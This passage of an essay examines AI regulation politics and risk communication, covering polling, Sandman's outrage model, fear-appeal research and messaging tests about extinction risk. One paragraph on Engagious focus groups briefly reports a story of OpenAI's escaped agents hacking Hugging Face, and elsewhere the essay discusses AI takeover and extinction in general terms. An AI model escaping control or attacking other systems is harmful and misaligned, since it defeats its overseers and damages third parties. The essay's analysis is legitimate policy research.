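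In June 2026, the federal government was testing some advanced models under agreements with the companies, and White House officials were considering a formal review, according to the background in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). In September, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen was still calling for mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

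Lawmakers have acted faster on some immediate harms than on others. Deepfake pornography and chatbots that encourage suicide have victims who are easy to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, after long conversations with a chatbot. California's companion chatbot bill was already before the legislature, but the publicity may have helped it pass. Biased software harms people who often never learn why they were rejected, and the laws against it have fared worse. Colorado postponed its law. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, but also to ban apps that create nude images of people.

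Vividness is one explanation for this difference. Another is that a ban on fake nude images burdens few legitimate businesses, while a law against biased decisions affects every employer and bank that uses the software. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell them apart from the record. Either way, vivid stories seem to have drawn attention to some immediate harms here, rather than away from them.

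### Whether catastrophe pushed other harms off the agenda

Critics who apply the distraction argument to governments say that a preoccupation with catastrophe makes them lose sight of documented harms. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts, written by a research institute that warns of extinction, an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and a research institute concerned with present injustice. They argue that each text makes one future look inevitable and so narrows the policies that seem worth considering, and that the extinction story shifts attention towards speculative risks. But they also note that the EU AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law, concentrates on present harms. Comparing three texts can show how these arguments work, but not whether a parliament dropped an issue because of them.

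Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue more broadly that what counts as the "worst case" depends on culture. Western researchers may think of a runaway superintelligence, while people in poorer countries may have more reason to fear depending on foreign systems whose rules they had no part in writing. If rich countries set the global agenda, this second fear could be neglected without anyone deciding to neglect it, and comparing American and European laws would not reveal the neglect. Gwagwa and Mollema argue from principle and don't count what the summits left out.

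The best evidence for displacement comes from Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was clearly setting aside one everyday harm to work on severe ones. But its new work also covered crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images, so the change favoured security over fairness more than it favoured future harms over present ones.

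Other evidence suggests that governments' priorities do not simply follow public fear. President Biden's executive order, issued five months after the extinction statement, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference, privacy and workers' rights. The EU added duties for the most capable models to its draft AI Act and kept the draft's rules on hiring and credit.

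Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million a year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the three groups that Oldenburg and Papyshev studied, rose from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year. Foundations take months to approve grants, so some of these decisions may predate the statement, and two recipients can't represent the whole field.

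Neither side can show what would have happened without the talk of extinction, but the setbacks to AI regulation since 2025 are some evidence. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed its provisions on both catastrophe and discrimination. The EU's delay looks more like displacement, because it postponed the rules on hiring and credit but left the duties for the most capable models in force. However, the Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards were not ready and that European businesses needed simpler rules. In both cases, the pressure against rules on present harms came mainly from people who wanted less regulation.

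### Who decides when few people are paying attention

The EPA studies assume that officials feel pressure from the public. They may feel little pressure over AI, because most people who worry about it don't rank it among the issues that matter most to them. Trippenbach and colleagues, who campaign on AI risk, argue that when few voters care much about an issue, officials and organised interests decide the outcome. They point to technology companies' lobbying and to the super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that support candidates who oppose AI regulation. Cryptocurrency companies had already used the same method with some success.

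SB 1047 fits this account. Polls showed that Californians supported the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, and covered them even when they weren't used in risky settings. His reasons may have been sincere, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome.

Lobbying has limits too. Technology companies had sought a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court instead.

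In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, only 16 per cent thought that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Half would let states regulate it until Congress acts, and 20 per cent would let them set their own rules. Sixty-five per cent wanted mandatory government review of powerful new models before release, and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Republicans and Democrats differed by only eight points on mandatory review.

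Support for regulation also remains high when pollsters mention a drawback. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

How much regulation people want depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters to choose between pairs of policies:

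| Choice | Per cent choosing the first | Per cent choosing the second |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems, or required safety measures | 8 | 78 |
| No regulation of AI systems, or a temporary ban on more powerful ones | 17 | 63 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or required safety measures | 21 | 66 |
| Local data centres without AI regulation, or no new local data centres | 21 | 57 |
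| No new local data centres, or local data centres with AI regulation | 38 | 47 |

A campaigner could truthfully report that either 63 or 21 per cent of voters want a ban. The poll's description of required safety measures mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. The poll did not include rules against biased decisions as an alternative, so its results don't indicate which risks voters would put first. Most voters seem to want firm rules short of a halt, a position that no federal law reflected when Quinnipiac asked.

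On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are ordinary harms, and a data centre next door is easy to picture. Some people may also have voted against a data centre because they couldn't vote on AI itself. That would fit the poll, in which opposition to local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent once the alternative included regulation of AI. The measures were mostly in places where opponents had already organised, so the results can't show how the whole country would vote.

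## What has been tried to inform the public, and what worked

Officials, companies and campaigners all try to shape how people see risks such as AI. Some want people to understand a danger well enough to decide for themselves, while others want them to act, for example by getting vaccinated or backing a law. A message can achieve one goal without the other. A leaflet that exaggerates the danger of tetanus might persuade more people to get vaccinated but leave them with a less accurate idea of the risk.

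### Numbers, comparisons and outrage

The simplest method is to give people the numbers, but the form of the numbers matters. In 1995 British drug regulators warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers later estimated that this led to about 13,000 extra abortions the following year. The risk had gone from about one in 7,000 to two in 7,000, and "one more woman in 7,000" gives a much better idea of the size of that change than "double the risk."

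Another method is to compare an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one. The nuclear industry compared reactors with cars and meteorites, with little success. In *Risk Communication* (1987), the consultant Peter Sandman explained why such comparisons rarely calm people, using an imaginary pollutant called dimethylmeatloaf that does less harm than peanut butter. He thought no communicator could get people to worry about the peanut butter instead, and that the public was right to take the pollutant more seriously, because a company puts it in their air, whereas they choose to eat peanut butter.

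Sandman called the expected death rate "hazard" and everything else that upsets people "outrage", and defined risk as hazard plus outrage. Outrage depends on more than 20 factors, such as whether people chose the risk, whether it is fair and whether the agency in charge listens to them. He compared a hazard that kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country, with one that has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within a decade. Both average 50 deaths a year, but Sandman expected people to accept the scattered deaths and reject the threat to the neighbourhood.

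Sandman's formula is a definition and can't be tested, because outrage has no unit. In *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*, Gruetzmacher (2024), who works on workplace health, says it has also caused confusion, because Sandman's "hazard" is what professionals call risk. Gruetzmacher prefers to multiply the two terms. Adding them means that outrage alone can make a harmless smell seem risky, and workers do panic over odours that tests show to be almost harmless. Multiplying them means that a deadly gas seems to carry no risk if it upsets nobody, which fits the many householders who ignore radon.

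The two also disagree about what outrage is. Sandman insists that its components are part of what people mean by risk, not distortions of it. Gruetzmacher sorts them into values, trust and bias, and counts dread and memorability as bias. On Gruetzmacher's view, a communicator should respect someone's objection that a risk is unfair, but may try to correct the impression that a memorable kind of accident is common.

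Sandman advised managers of small hazards to reduce outrage through steps such as admitting past misbehaviour, giving others credit for improvements and sharing control. This advice comes from experience and the rating studies, not from trials of the formula, though it fits the Vermont GM labels, which at least did not frighten people. He added in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (1991) that companies usually can't reduce outrage much until they change their own organisations. By this reasoning, an AI company would calm people more by letting outsiders inspect its safety work than by running reassuring advertisements.

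### Starting from what people believe

Communicators who use numbers or comparisons assume they know what the audience is missing. In the mental models method, which Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Granger Morgan helped develop at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers first find out what that is. They map how experts think a hazard causes harm and what prevents it. Then they interview ordinary people with open questions, compare the answers with the experts' map, and survey a larger group to see how common each mistaken belief is. The message focuses on information that would fill the gaps and change what people do.

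Radon shows why this helps. The gas decays within days, and better ventilation usually solves the problem, but some people said in interviews that it would contaminate a house permanently, as they imagined radioactive waste would. People who believe this have little reason to test for radon, even if a leaflet says it kills many people. When the researchers tested their own leaflets against the EPA's, readers of both learned the basic facts, but readers of the new ones were better at working out what a householder should do.

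A chatbot leaflet written this way would spend little space on the facts chatbots make up, which users already notice, and more on problems users can't see, such as where the training data came from. The method is harder to use for extinction because experts disagree about whether an AI could resist control, so they can't agree on a map of how extinction would happen.

Public deliberation gives people time to weigh opposing expert views instead of a finished message. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a random sample, send everyone balanced briefing papers, let small groups question experts from several sides, and survey people before and after. Texas electricity companies held a series of these from 1996 to 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about 52 to 84 per cent. That is a large change for one weekend, but the result depends on who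 chooses the papers and experts, and only a few hundred people take part each time. The British GM debate showed the problems that can arise when participants volunteer instead of being randomly selected.

### When frightening messages work

Health campaigns often use fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and how it will harm people who don't follow the advice. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

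One influential theory holds that frightened people act against a danger if they think the recommended action would protect them. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, by looking away or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Psychologists split this judgment into response efficacy, the belief that the action works ("the vaccine prevents tetanus"), and self-efficacy, the belief that one can do it ("getting the vaccine is easy").

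*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 27,372 participants. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants and coded self-efficacy and response efficacy separately. Both compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.

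| Kind of message | Average effect | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| With a statement about either kind of efficacy | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Without one | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Asks people to do something once | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Asks people to do something repeatedly | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
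| Says that the action works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Does not mention whether the action works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Says that people can do it | 0.29 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Does not mention whether people can do it | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| About the environment or society | 0.06 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw a frightening message went along with it more than about 61 per cent of the comparison group did. Messages without an efficacy statement still worked a little, so the strong version of the theory, in which they backfire, looks wrong. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

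These averages compare different studies, and campaigns that mention a solution may differ in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked separately at 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information. Frightening messages that included this information were more effective than those that omitted it or gave discouraging information, with a large effect size of about 0.8. Telling people that they could take the recommended action (self-efficacy) had no detectable added effect, but only one of the 84 manuscripts in the main analysis varied self-efficacy independently, so this finding is less secure.

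The research also rarely measures behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles in which frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2012), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They advised using threats only after a pilot study shows that the campaign raises people's sense of efficacy.

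Warnings about extinction from AI meet few of these conditions. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated, but signing a petition against runaway AI may change nothing. The effect of 0.06 for environmental and social topics is also a reason for caution, since AI resembles those topics more than it resembles tetanus, although Tannenbaum and colleagues put the figure for a similar group at 0.24. All these studies count a message as successful if people move towards its advice, so a campaign that terrified people into acting on a trivial danger would score well.

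### Three tests on AI

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages meant to get people to act on AI risk. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk; the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank; and Blue State, a campaign agency. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 vote and other traits. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

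Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the wording. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Asking people to pick the best and worst messages stops them from calling everything compelling, but it only ranks the messages. It doesn't measure how many people each one would move to act. With only three messages per theme, the results also depend heavily on how each message happened to be worded. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for its whole theme. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the strongest theme may therefore not produce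 the action that campaigners want.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The first explanation looks the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, and when Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of that theory's predictions about when mentioning death helps or hurts a frightening message, none held up. Fear-appeal research suggests another possible reason, that people don't know of anything effective they could do about extinction.

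In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they react to a script as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports support for six policies: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

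The first script's warnings from AI company heads did not convince conservatives. The second script replaced them with the story of how OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified. Engagious credits it with a sizeable effect, but other parts of the script also changed, and the two rounds were weeks apart. Participants also began to mention *The Terminator* and other films, though the new script had brought up Hollywood.

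Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for "safety guardrails", and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor the client. It also tested a script of arguments from imagined optimists and found them weak. A fairer test would use arguments written by real opponents. Still, the policies had support among people who didn't fear catastrophe, which suggests that campaigners may not need to frighten anyone to win support.

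The third test measured beliefs about extinction directly. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

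About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range around 50 per cent to the one around 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because the median could only jump from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

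| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate (per cent) | Lowered it (per cent) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

People who came to hear a talk with that title were already worried. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, but that question did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. There was no comparison group or later survey. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel pressure to agree, even when they answer anonymously.

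Kestin and Soares interpret the results as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a one-sided sales pitch would also make people more confident. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people who had known less tended to give higher ones. If the evening had mainly passed on what experts know, newcomers should have ended up closer to the experts. The experts may also have heard the arguments years before and already adjusted. Only questions about understanding could separate these explanations, such as asking people to state the best objection to what they had heard. None of the three AI studies asked anything like that, though the radon researchers did check what their readers could work out.

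### Leading with what moves people, or with what seems gravest

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners whose greatest fear is extinction to talk first about harms to jobs and children. They argue that voters who care about these harms will demand measures such as testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help to prevent catastrophes. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda.

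There is a decent ethical case for this. Job losses and harm to children matter in themselves, and a campaign that addresses people's own worries treats those worries as important. Communicators also routinely choose what to emphasize. To reduce a teenager's cancer risk, a doctor may warn that smoking causes bad breath. Few people would call this deceit, since the claim is true and the doctor would readily admit the reason for making it. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction warnings don't seem to reduce concern about immediate harms, so communicators needn't choose between the two messages.

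A campaign is most open to the charge of manipulation when it relies on people misjudging how likely a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the death of Adam Raine leads people to think such cases are more common than they may be, and recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who hears the story learns that a chatbot can contribute to a suicide, which is worth knowing, but may misjudge the danger to their own child. The strategy could also fail. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that angry voters might get age limits on chatbots and symbolic bans instead of audits. People who discovered that a campaign about children was really about extinction might trust it less the next time, and Slovic's work suggests that trust comes back slowly.

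Personal stories can also draw attention away from the policy behind them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people imagine how distant policy risks, such as those to science funding, would affect their own lives. The tool made such risks feel closer, but 13 per cent of the responses about its failures described focusing on the personal predicament instead of the policy. According to the paper, taking an active part in writing the story reduces the risk of manipulation but doesn't remove it.

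The alternative is to lead with the most serious danger. People can't consent to a risk that nobody has told them about, and specialists who believe extinction is likely would be hiding their main reason for wanting regulation if they spoke only of jobs. The Harvard event suggests that some newcomers will listen to the argument when someone makes it at length. But a speaker who sincerely puts the risk at 90 per cent can still mislead an audience that never hears how much other experts disagree, and a frightening claim about extinction can exploit dread just as a story about a child can.

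In *Outrage Management*, Sandman says that raising outrage does good only if the hazard is big, and reducing it does good only if the hazard is small. The rule works for drink-driving, where the deaths are on record. For extinction from AI, the answer depends on the speaker's own estimate of the hazard, so Yampolskiy and LeCun could both follow the rule and run opposite campaigns. The rule applies to companies too, since an AI firm that reassures the public is also betting that the hazard is small.

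Communicators on every side could say how common a harm is, how sure they are, who disagrees and what they want people to do. This would largely answer the charge of manipulation, and naming an action that works should also make the message more effective. The other details may weaken it. As with the donations for Rokia, a campaigner who adds honest statistics to a child's story may raise less money or win fewer signatures.
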